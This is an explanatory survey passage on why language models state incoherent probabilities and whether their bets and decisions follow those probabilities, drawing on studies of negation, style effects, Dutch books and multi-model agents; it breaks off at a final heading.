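Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, attribute incoherent probabilities to the way models handle logical words. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and combines these lists using learned weights, and it processes "not" the same way as any other token. In logic, however, "not" is an operation that turns a statement with probability p into one with probability 1 − p.

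Their main proposition is about *strong hallucination*, which occurs when a model's probabilities differ significantly from those of every coherent distribution. They claim that any model that chooses its output from a probability distribution over strings of text must strongly hallucinate if either of these conditions holds:

- Some string other than a sentence and its negation has a probability above zero.
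- The distribution covers sentences that are true by logic alone, or the steps of a valid deduction.

Coherence requires the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. But the probabilities a language model assigns to all strings also add up to 1, so the sentence and its negation must total less than 1 if any other string has a nonzero probability. Coherence also requires every logical truth to have a probability of 1, which is impossible here because there are many logical truths and their probabilities can total at most 1.

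Asher and Bhar illustrate this with a language of four sentences. Suppose they are "it will rain", "it will not rain", "it will be windy" and "it will rain or it will not rain". If the model assigns 25% to "it will rain", 25% to "it will be windy" and 0% to "it will not rain", it can assign at most 50% to the last sentence, although that sentence is certain to be true. A bookmaker could then get the model to bet against it.

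The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns the probability that a model will *write* a sentence, not the probability it states for the event. A model might write many things other than "it will rain" or "it will not rain", so its probabilities of writing those two sentences need not add up to 100%. It can meet the conditions of the proposition and still state coherent probabilities, such as 70% for rain and 30% for no rain. The proof also doesn't depend on how the model represents "not", so it would apply equally to a system that handled negation perfectly.

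Cho and Koshiyama found that the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite totaled more than 100% on average for 14 of 16 models. If string probabilities explained stated ones, the totals should be less than 100%.

In another proposition, Asher and Bhar claim that a long enough chain of reasoning will surely contain a logical error, because each added step lowers the probability of the whole chain. But any long text has a low probability, largely because there are so many ways to word it, so a low probability for one exact wording does not imply a mistake.

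The problem they describe with representation may still explain some failures. They show that BERT-base, an early language model, gave "Chicago" as the completion of both "The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition was held in" and the same sentence with "was not held in". A model that overlooked "not" when stating probabilities would give an event and its opposite the same probability, perhaps 80% each. The smallest model Dragonevskiy tested often came close to this in one answer format.

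Larger models clearly take account of the word "not". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 35% to a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan and 88% to there being none, whereas a model that ignored the word would have given similar figures. The models in Cho and Koshiyama's test also gave the right figure for the opposite event when the scenario stated the event's probability. Since these models can handle negation, their conflicting probabilities need another explanation.

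### Two authors who disagree

A theorem by Dragonevskiy implies that even a model that learned its training text perfectly could state incoherent probabilities. Suppose the text comes from two authors, Anna and Ben, who write equally often about whether a drug works. Anna always says it works, and Ben always says it doesn't. Anna writes 60% of her sentences in a formal style and 40% in a casual one, while Ben does the reverse.

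Suppose a model's training text contains 100 sentences about a drug by Anna, who always says that it works, and 100 by Ben, who always says that it doesn't. Anna writes 60 of her sentences formally and 40 casually, while Ben writes 40 formally and 60 casually. The claim that the drug works then appears in 60% of the formal sentences and 40% of the casual ones. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the words that come next, and a model scores best by matching these frequencies. The ideal model therefore gives the same claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one.

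An arbitrageur asks in both styles, buys a contract at 0.4, sells one at 0.6, and gains 0.2 whether or not the drug works. In general, if the correlation between style and author is ρ, the two prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the gain is ρ. Dragonevskiy counts one contract on each side, so the profit per unit of total stake is half as much, or 0.1 in this example. More data or a larger model would not close the gap, because 0.6 and 0.4 are the correct answers to the question the model is trained to answer.

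Dragonevskiy describes the fault as a mismatch between the imitation that training rewards and the advice that users want. Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is behaving rationally, because a formal style in the training text is evidence that Anna is writing, but argues that users can choose any style for their questions and that the choice reveals nothing about the drug. The model doesn't learn in training which styles its users will treat as interchangeable.

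The reply seems right, because even in the training text, style indicates who is writing and not whether the writer is correct. The 0.6 is a good forecast of what the next sentence will claim, but it would be a good forecast about the drug only if formal writers were right more often. Even then, it would be a mistake to apply it to a user who happens to write formally.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots, because developers train models further after they have learned from text. The theorem also explains only part of the evidence. It implies that probabilities conflict between styles but are coherent within each one, since the ideal model gives "the drug does not work" 0.4 after a formal question. Dragonevskiy found large conflicts between Russian and English answer formats, which fits this pattern, although that comparison was exploratory.

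The theorem cannot explain the arbitrage profits in Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, where all 14 questions about a stock had the same style. It also doesn't explain why an irrelevant remark could raise the profit tenfold, since the same remark accompanied every question in the set.

### Do models estimate probabilities as people do?

Zhu and Griffiths noticed that models' errors resembled people's, and suggested a common cause. They drew on the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment which supposes that people have a coherent sense of how likely events are but cannot consult it directly. To estimate the chance of rain, someone imagines a number of days, N, and counts the rainy ones, x. A handful of imagined days is unreliable, so the person blends the count with a prior expectation that pulls the answer towards the middle. In the simplest version, the estimate is

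(x + β)/(N + 2β),

as if the person had imagined β extra rainy days and β extra dry ones. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

[N/(N + 2β)] × θ + β/(N + 2β).

With ten imagined days and β = 1, an underlying probability of 20% gives an average answer of 25%.

On average, each answer is therefore a scaled-down version of the underlying probability plus a fixed amount, here 1/12. In the expression P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), the scaled-down probabilities cancel, leaving two fixed amounts minus one, so the expression averages 1/12 instead of zero. An expression with equal numbers of positive and negative terms averages zero, and one with two more positive terms than negative averages 2/12. Zhu and Griffiths's results follow this pattern. The theory also implies that repeated answers have variance Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)², which is largest when θ is 50%, matching the upside-down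 U in their data.

A rival theory, *probability theory plus noise*, uses no prior and supposes instead that people misread some of the imagined cases. If they misread each one with probability d, their average answer is (1 − 2d)θ + d, which is again a scaled-down probability plus a fixed amount. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between the two theories.

Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler because of another theorem by de Finetti. If the order of the items in a sequence does not matter, predicting the next item is equivalent to inferring a hidden cause and averaging over what it might be. Word order does matter, and Zhu and Griffiths concede that the assumption might not strictly hold for tokens, though they think it may be a useful approximation for meanings. Their derivation also treats the model's most likely answer as roughly equal to the average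 answer, although Goldstein's election example shows that the two can be far apart.

The theory describes those older models well on average, but it faces three difficulties as an explanation:

- The errors remained, slightly smaller, at a temperature of zero, when the model always writes its likeliest token. Random drawing of words therefore cannot be the sampling in question. It would have to happen somewhere inside the model's computation, and Zhu and Griffiths do not say where.
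- With a prior that pulls towards 50%, the average answers for an event and its opposite add up to exactly 100%. GPT-5.4's averaged 110%. A lopsided prior could produce this total, but it would have to lean the other way for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 92.3%.
- One mechanism shared by all models should push their answers to the same questions in the same direction. In Potash's test, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct estimates were on average higher than the weighted averages of its other answers, by 0.14 in log-odds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were lower by 0.11.

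### Starting again in every chat

Someone who says that rain is 60% likely will probably remember this when asked how likely it is to stay dry. A model asked the second question in a new chat has the same network but no record of its first answer, so it has to work out the second from scratch.

The incoherence in the stock example used earlier to explain the linear program seems to come from a counting error. The prompt listed 60 past returns, and the three conflicting probabilities, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places. The model seems to have counted 24 returns in one narrow range and 23 in the other, and then, in a third chat, 49 in both together instead of 47. If the third chat had included the earlier counts, the model could have caught the discrepancy.

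This is one particularly incoherent set of answers, so it does not show that miscounting is the usual cause. But miscounting would also explain why giving the model a table of counts made it more coherent.

A model can give coherent answers in separate calls without a shared record. Potash's models were almost perfectly coherent across calls when the prompt stated every probability and the problem was a plain calculation. Conflicts arise when the model makes mistakes or has to use judgment, and different questions lead it to different results. For example, each question might lead the model to consider reasons for the outcome it names. This would push the combined probability of a Democratic win and a win by any other candidate above 100%, but none of these experiments tests this explanation.

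The mistakes also differ from model to model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers disagreed most, its direct estimate was usually further from the truth than the weighted average of its other answers. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weighted average was further off. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most questions and consistently wrong on a few, mainly because it misjudged the hidden fact, such as whether a source was careful.

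### Noise or inability?

Random noise cannot be the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because averaging its repeated answers removed little of the arbitrage profit. Noise may matter more for other models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed. But Potash tested each wording only once, so the scatter combines the effect of the wording with chance variation. Repeating identical prompts would separate the two.

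Inability to state coherent probabilities is also a poor explanation, since GPT-OSS-120B's answers were coherent almost to within rounding error when it was given all 14 questions together. But this does not show that the model has a coherent set of probabilities that it fails to report when asked about one event at a time.

Some researchers have looked for coherent probabilities inside the model. Hofweber, Hase, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2024) define a model's strength of belief by its next-token probabilities and argue that norms of coherence apply to some models. Goldstein replies that these internal probabilities are not beliefs, because they do not combine with desires to produce actions. Even if he is right, the probabilities might still be coherent.

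*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) examined this with questions about dice, for which the true probabilities are known. It mainly used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that newer ones have replaced. Asked for intuitive estimates of 480 events and their opposites, the model gave pairs of probabilities whose sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.14.

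Zhu and colleagues then took the list of numbers that the model computes at the end of each question, and trained a second network to compress that list and rebuild it. The network also had to produce the list for the opposite question after flipping the sign of one compressed number. They interpreted that number as log-odds, so flipping its sign turns a probability of p into 1 − p. The sum of the probabilities they recovered for a question and its opposite differed from 1 by only 0.04.

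Much of that coherence came from the method. Without the sign-flipping step, the average error was 0.35, worse than for the stated probabilities. Simply rescaling each pair of stated probabilities to add up to 1 reduced the error to 0.002. The recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones. The second network was never given the true probabilities, but its estimates still had a correlation of 0.73 with them, about the same as the model's own answers. The model's internal activity therefore carries information about how likely the events are, but this does not show that the information is coherent before the method imposes a rule on it.

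Zhu and colleagues also put each event and its opposite in one prompt and let the model reason before answering. Its answers became more coherent and more accurate. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

Separate calculation fits more of these results than any other explanation, but partly because it is so vague about where the mistakes come from. Researchers could learn more by giving a model its notes from an earlier chat, such as its counts or its list of hypotheses, but not the probability it stated. If the conflicts disappeared, the cause would be how the model gathers and weighs the evidence. If they remained, the cause would be how it turns the same evidence into a number.

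## Do models bet on the probabilities they state?

Gemini's two election answers, 50% and 55%, cost an agent money only if it trades on them. Some agents are built to do this. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent in which ordinary code sets the size of each bet. If the forecast is p and the contract costs q, the program spends a quarter of the Kelly bet. The Kelly bet is a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of the agent's funds, and it makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if p is correct. Suppose a program like this had $10,000 and received Gemini's answers while the two contracts were selling at 0.49 and 0.54. Because both prices would be below the forecasts, it would buy about 100 of each for $103 in all, and get back between $100 and $101 whoever won.

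When a model chooses its own trades, they may not match its stated probabilities, in one of two ways. The model may act on different probabilities, for example by stating 50% but always trading as if the chance were 40%. Or it may act on no stable probabilities, for example by buying a contract for 0.60 in one chat and selling the same contract for 0.50 in another. Whether a model does either is a question about its behaviour, and it arises whether or not betting odds are a good definition of belief.

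### Bets that contradict forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared seven models' stated probabilities with their actions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small, all of which newer models have since replaced.

The first experiment used 366 Metaculus questions, all opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers obtained each model's probability both as a written number and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market's probability and $100, and told it to maximize either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money by betting. Under either goal, the model should bet on "yes" if its own probability is higher than the market's, and on "no" if it is lower.

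A warm-up with a fair coin showed that most models understood the task. The market probability of heads was 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount every time. The others at least chose the right side, except Gemma, which chose the wrong side in two of its four trials.

On the real questions, each model bet on the side its stated probability favoured at most 79% of the time, whichever goal and kind of probability the researchers used. The GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a stake of zero would have been.

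Noise alone cannot explain the GPT results, because a model that chose sides at random would be right half the time. The models also tended to choose the same sides under both goals, with a correlation of about 0.9. They seem to have based their bets on something fairly stable that differed from their stated probabilities.

It is less clear why the models' bets differed from their stated probabilities. Learning from the market price does not fully explain this, because a forecaster who starts at 70%, sees a market price of 50% and moves to 60% should still bet on "yes". But the betting prompt told the model to form a new estimate, and Pal and colleagues compared the bet with a probability from a different chat. A model could therefore bet in line with its new estimate and still count as inconsistent. The prompt also required a bet even if the model agreed with the market, and the example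 prompt in the paper shows only a "yes" bet, which may have drawn models to that side.

### Looking things up and backing down

In the second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct, and the models were told to use it only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by the model's confidence and measured whether searches became rarer as confidence rose, without assuming any right level of confidence for searching. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if searches fall steadily as confidence rises, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if searches rise steadily. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and those for Mistral's written confidence and Llama's token probabilities were close to 0.

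The third experiment challenged the model's answers with remarks such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A consistent model should keep the answers it is confident about more often than the ones it doubts. The questions covered computer code, facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. These are the average scores, using confidence from token probabilities:

| Model | Consistency when challenged |
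|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 |

For the three open models, the researchers also measured confidence by sampling 100 answers and counting how many matched the model's most likely answer. With this measure, Llama's score rose to 0.59, so the same model can look erratic or fairly consistent depending on how the tester measures confidence.

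Better calibration did not reliably lead to more consistent action. Across the three experiments, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. Written probabilities had a much smaller average calibration error than token probabilities (0.13 against 0.43), yet the models' actions followed them less closely. Calibration does not depend on what a model does, so even a perfectly calibrated model can act against its probabilities.

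But seven models are too few to show that calibration and consistency are unrelated. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance, and none of the correlations with calibration is that high.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are partly right. The methods used to ask a model for its confidence may not reveal the confidence it acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence.

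### When a stated probability cannot be the agent's belief

A mismatched bet might reflect unusual preferences instead of a different belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore looked for tests that work without knowing what the agent wants. They consider agents that choose better actions more often but not always. Formally, the agent's probabilities λₐ of taking each action a maximize

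Σₐ λₐ E[u(a, θ)] − C(λ),

where θ is the true state, u(a, θ) is the value of action a in that state, and E is the average under the agent's beliefs. C is any strictly convex function, and including it allows for random choices and for habits that are costly to break. If the stated probabilities are the beliefs of such an agent, its behaviour must satisfy two conditions.

The first is *sufficiency*, which means that the action must add no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses it in only 50. If 22 of those 50 turn out to be ill, compared with 8 of the other 50, the diagnoses contain information that the stated 30% leaves out. An agent that really believed 30% in every case might diagnose at random, but its diagnoses would then be unrelated to which patients were ill.

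The second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. If the data meet both conditions, an agent of this kind that believed the stated probabilities could have produced them. This does not prove that the model believes them, because a model that misreported its beliefs carefully enough could also meet both conditions.

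Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort, all now superseded. The models had to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. For each task, they sampled 200 cases and ran each case five times, asking for the probability and the decision in separate chats. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

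To test sufficiency, they estimated how much information the action carried about the patient's condition beyond the stated probability. They also trained one program to predict the condition from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. To test direction, they sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and used a linear program to search for values of the three actions that would make the choices shift in the right direction from group to group.

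| Model | Tasks where sufficiency failed | Average cut in prediction error from knowing the action | Tasks where direction failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4 of 4 | 6.2% | none |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4 of 4 | 4.9% | none |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 of 4 | 5.1% | none |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 of 4 | 15.2% | fever |

Every model failed sufficiency on every task, but by very different amounts. On the diabetes task, knowing the action cut the prediction error by about 30% for Llama and by less than 1% for the other three models. Llama's failure of direction on the fever task was statistically clear but tiny.

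Sufficiency can also fail when a model reports and acts on the same belief. If the model reports that belief with some random error, its action will add information, just as a second thermometer does when both measure the same temperature. Stakes that differ between patients could have a similar effect. An agent might think a missed diagnosis is worse in an older patient while also underestimating older patients' risk. Its diagnoses would then identify ill patients better than its stated probabilities do, even if it believed those probabilities. Yamin and colleagues rule out this second possibility by assuming that an action's value depends only on whether the patient is ill. They need some such assumption because values that could vary freely between patients would explain any behaviour.

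A model can act consistently with its probabilities even if those probabilities are incoherent. Yamin and colleagues also ran a weighted-average check like Potash's, and the models that did well on the tests of whether they acted on their probabilities did not necessarily do well on it.

### Models that follow their numbers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for noisy reports. They asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and the results of social-science experiments. Each case came with 16 separate prompts, which asked for a written probability, two ratings of likelihood and 13 decisions. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision,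 they assumed that

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, with β positive,

so that a higher z always makes acting more likely.

For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some responses predicted the others well. Given two cases, the prediction put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, the written probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models' written probabilities were much less informative.

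Smolin and Wilder also put the same choice to models in three forms. One told the model to act if the probability was above one third, another said that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. All three imply the same threshold for an agent that maximizes its expected score. Weaker models used different thresholds for different forms, and often bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed threshold in all three.

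This is the best evidence that capable models act on the probabilities they state, and it suggests that the results for GPT-4o partly reflect a weakness of older models. But an arbitrageur can profit from discrepancies of one or two percentage points, and a prediction can rank most cases correctly and still miss differences that small.

In other experiments, stated confidence predicted behaviour even when it was a poor predictor of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later choose whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) directly manipulated a confidence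 signal in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. As they raised the signal from its lowest setting to its highest, the share of questions the model declined to answer fell from 66.5% to 7.0%.

Models seem to be worse at taking the stakes into account. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and deducted λ points for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% when the penalty is 10. Models kept answering nearly everything as the penalty rose to 100. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence 40% of the time, and GPT-5 mini's were consistent 26% of the time.

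These findings are compatible. A model can be more likely to act at 80% confidence than at 60% and still fail to account for how bad a mistake would be. This failure matters more for a Dutch book, because the arbitrageur makes money from the price at which the agent will trade.

A model's willingness to act can also change while its stated probability barely moves. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models increasing amounts of evidence that could not settle the questions they were asked. The rate at which they committed to an answer rose by 48 percentage points, but their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%.

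Agents sometimes fail to carry out their plans. In *KellyBench* (2026), a long betting test, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating Kelly bets but never managed to call it. In the end, it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one football match.

### Protection and exposure

Trading at prices that differ from its stated probabilities can protect an agent from a Dutch book. Suppose an agent gives Gemini's answers of 50% and 55% but, like the weaker models that were reluctant to bet, buys a contract only at a discount of at least five cents. It will pay at most 0.45 and 0.50 for the two election contracts, or 0.95 for a pair that is sure to pay 1. If it also demands a premium before selling, a Dutch book based on its stated probabilities fails.

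A gap between stated probabilities and bets can also expose an agent to arbitrage when its stated probabilities are coherent. If it gives each of the two possible results 50% but will pay 0.55 for a contract on either, an arbitrageur can sell it both for 1.10, although together they pay out only 1. A test of the stated probabilities alone would not detect this.

Wang and colleagues closed the gap by applying the optimal decision rule to the model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide. GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. An agent built this way makes better use of the model's information, but because it acts directly on the stated probabilities, any incoherence in them carries over into its actions.

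### Inferring beliefs from choices

A tester can infer an agent's beliefs from what it buys instead of relying on the probabilities it states. Andrews proposes using a theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015 for this. The tester offers claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world, and the agent spends a fixed budget on them at several different sets of prices. The theorem gives the exact condition under which one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain all the purchases. It assumes that the agent's utility is concave, meaning that an extra dollar never becomes worth more to the agent as it gets richer.

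Take two states, rain and dry, and an agent that spends $100 at each of two sets of prices for the same day's weather.

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | $0.60 | $0.40 | 120 | 70 |
| Second purchase | $0.30 | $0.70 | 65 | 115 |

The first purchase leaves the agent richer if it rains than if it stays dry, so an extra dollar is worth no more to it if it rains. It still paid 1.5 times as much for rain claims, which makes sense only if it considers rain at least 1.5 times as likely as dry weather and so gives rain a probability of at least 60%. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that it considers dry weather at least 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.33 times as likely as rain, so its probability of rain must be at most 30%, which contradicts the first result.

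Echenique and Saito's condition generalizes this argument. The tester lists pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first in each pair, so that each state and each purchase appears first as often as it appears second. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the claim with the larger payoff by the price of the other claim. The product of these ratios must never exceed 1. Here it is 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5.

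The agent has also made a Dutch book against itself. It spent $200 and holds 185 claims of each kind, so it loses $15 whether or not it rains. This could have happened even if it stated coherent probabilities throughout, 45% for rain and 55% for dry. But choices can fail the test without causing a sure loss. If the agent had bought far more dry claims the second time, it would have gained in dry weather, but no single belief would have explained its choices.

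Andrews also turns the test into a score. The tester multiplies the larger payoff in every comparison by a factor e of at most 1, and ignores a comparison once the reduced payoff is no longer the larger. The score is a penalty of 1 − E, where E is the largest e at which the choices pass the test. In the example, the conflict disappears when the 120 rain claims are reduced to 70, so E is 70/120 ≈ 0.58 and the penalty is about 0.42.

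If the choices pass the test, they narrow down the agent's belief. Suppose an agent buys more rain claims than dry claims when rain costs $0.40 and dry costs $0.60, but more dry claims when both cost $0.50. It must then put the probability of rain between 40% and 50%. A tester could compare this range with the probability the agent states.

Andrews knows of no one who has run this test on language models. People often fail it. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that people's purchases respond to prices in the direction the theory predicts, but too weakly to fit it. So a model that failed might still have beliefs in the loose way that people do, and if it failed less badly than the one in the example, we could still estimate those beliefs roughly.

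## What happens when an agent combines several model calls?

Agents often split a task among several model calls. A planner might break a forecasting problem into questions, send each one to a specialist model and combine the answers. Those answers may conflict, and each specialist may have no information about the others' questions.

Two forecasters who are each coherent can be open to a Dutch book together, like the husband and wife mentioned earlier. *On rereading Savage* (2021) suggests calling such a pair incoherent if they share their finances, since the loss then falls on both. An agent's specialists are similar because their answers feed into the same decisions.

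Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four models about the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026. Each model estimated the probability that the company would come from a different sector: infrastructure, model development, applications, or anything else. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its sector 39%, Llama 3.3 70B gave 67%, GPT-5.4 mini gave 71% and GPT-5.4 nano gave 73%. Only one sector can win, but the probabilities add up to 250%. An arbitrageur could sell the combined agent a quarter of a contract on each sector, collect 0.625 and pay out 0.25, for a profit of 0.375. This was the worst of 100 similar cases.

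### When do coherent parts make a coherent whole?

Kotawala proves that when each question belongs to one component and the agent copies that component's answer unchanged, coherent components guarantee a coherent agent if and only if no constraint links one component's questions to another's.

Suppose one component answers questions about tomorrow's weather and another answers questions about an election. Every combination of weather and election result is logically possible. If each component is coherent, a single probability distribution can match all their answers, for example one that treats the weather and the election as independent. The two may not be independent, but coherence requires only that some distribution fits the answers.

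Suppose one component gives the probability of a Democratic win and another gives the probability of any other result. Each answers only one question, so it can coherently give any number from 0 to 1, and nothing in either component makes the two numbers add up to 1. Whenever a constraint links components, some set of answers will satisfy each component's own rules but break the shared one. This half of the theorem shows that conflicts are possible, but not how common they are.

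Kotawala measures a conflict by its *residual*, the straight-line distance from the assembled probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. When exactly one of m outcomes will happen and the probabilities' total differs from 1 by D, the residual is usually D/√m, while the arbitrage profit is D/m. The residual in the flotation case is 1.50/2 = 0.75, twice the arbitrage profit. Gemini's election answers of 50% and 55% would have a residual of 0.05/√2 ≈ 0.035.

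The agent could avoid the problem by having every specialist answer every question and averaging their answers. If each specialist is coherent, the average is too, because the set of coherent probability assignments is convex. But with four specialists this takes four times as many calls, and the agent sends each question to only one specialist to avoid those extra calls.

Averaging can make consistent estimates inconsistent. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. The averages are €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which imply a total of €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of the total is about €3,016 billion. Averaging conditional probabilities can cause the same problem, because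 they also involve multiplication. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 20% for A, 20% for B given A, and 4% for both events, while another gives 80%, 80% and 64%. Both forecasters are coherent, but their averages are 50%, 50% and 34%, and coherence would require the last figure to be 25%.

Even without conditional questions, the medians of several forecasts may not add up to 100%. If three forecasters give three possible outcomes 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each outcome is 30%, and the total is 90%. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) takes medians of five forecasts of whether company takeovers will go through. These medians add up to 100% for a question with two possible answers, because the median for "no" is always 100% minus the median for "yes", but they may not add up for a question with three. The system avoids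 the routing problem because, after several agents share the research, one model reads all their reports and states all the probabilities.

### How often do the parts conflict?

Kotawala's main experiment used 134 question sets each for negation, "and" and "or" from Paleka and colleagues' tests, and 67 *partitions* (lists of outcomes of which exactly one will happen) from the prediction market Polymarket. The four models from the flotation case answered every question eight times. Kotawala averaged each model's answers and projected them onto the coherent set, so each model was coherent about each question set. A program then picked a model at random for each question and kept only that model's answer. It did this four times for each of the 469 sets, producing 1,876 assembled lists.

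A control used four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of the four models. The average residuals in the table come from smaller samples than the percentages do.

| Type of question set | Lists with a positive residual | Average residual, four models | Average residual, four runs of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| Negation | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| Or | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 |
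| And | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 |

The failure percentages partly reflect the design. The program picks one of four models for each question, so a quarter of the time it picks the same model for both questions in a negation pair, and the residual is zero. Negation therefore could not have failed in much more than 75% of cases. "And" and "or" sets fail less often because the rules allow a range of answers, while the answers for negations and partitions must add up to an exact total.

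The percentages also include tiny conflicts. Of the 1,770 lists that Kotawala later used for simulated bets, half had a residual of 0.004 or less, and a quarter had a residual above 0.154.

One of the largest conflicts was in an "or" set. The assembled list gave probabilities of 0% for A, 2% for B, and 92% for "A or B". Claude supplied the answers for A and "A or B", and a GPT model supplied the one for B. Claude's own answers were coherent, so Claude must have given B about 92%. The two models disagreed sharply about B, and the agent combined the GPT model's probability for B with an answer that depended on Claude's.

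In the simpler cases, the average residual depends only on how much the models disagree. Suppose one model gives an event 60% and its opposite 40%, and another gives 70% and 30%. Random routing picks the same model for both questions half the time, and the total is then 100%. Otherwise the total is 90% or 110%, and the squared residual is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. The average squared residual is therefore 0.0025. In general, the average squared residual for a negation or partition with m questions is the variance between models on each question, summed over the questions and divided by m. Kotawala's formula came within 7% of the observed average for every type except "and", where the observed value was 17% lower. For negations and partitions, this mostly confirms the arithmetic, since the formula is exact for random routing unless a correction would push a probability below zero.

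### One model, or better models

Using one model for every question reduced the residual but did not remove it. The residual from four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 was 22% to 60% as large as the residual from the four models, depending on the type of question.

Kotawala also ran Claude at a temperature of zero and found a residual of 0.096 for negations, almost four times the figure at the usual temperature. Kotawala concludes that sampling noise does not cause the residual. The result is hard to interpret, because if each run's answers were coherent before the mixing, as in the main experiment, only differences between runs could produce a residual, and runs at temperature zero should hardly differ. Another test, with three of the four models, is better evidence against noise. Increasing the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 would have averaged away much of any noise, but the residual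 barely changed.

Copies of one model can disagree because they find different information. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) examined agents built on GPT-5.4 that forecast whether a share price would end in a given range. In 91.8% of forecasts, the agent assumed a standard distribution for the price and calculated the probability from it. Some agents took the volatility from option prices, some from past price movements, and some from both. The study did not test coherence, but these differences could lead to conflicting probabilities. Suppose one agent assumes a standard deviation of 5% and gives a 68% chance that the price will stay within 5% of its current level. Another assumes 10% and gives a 62% chance that the price will move by more than 5%. With normally distributed returns, both calculations are correct, but the two probabilities add up to 130% instead of 100%.

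More capable models had smaller disagreements, but just as often. Kotawala repeated the partition test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The residual was positive in 97.8% of 268 lists, compared with 94% for the original models, but its average size fell by 39%, from 0.118 to 0.072. For four outcomes, that is like the total probability falling from 124% to 114%. Newer models have since replaced most of the four tested.

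### Specialists that see only one question

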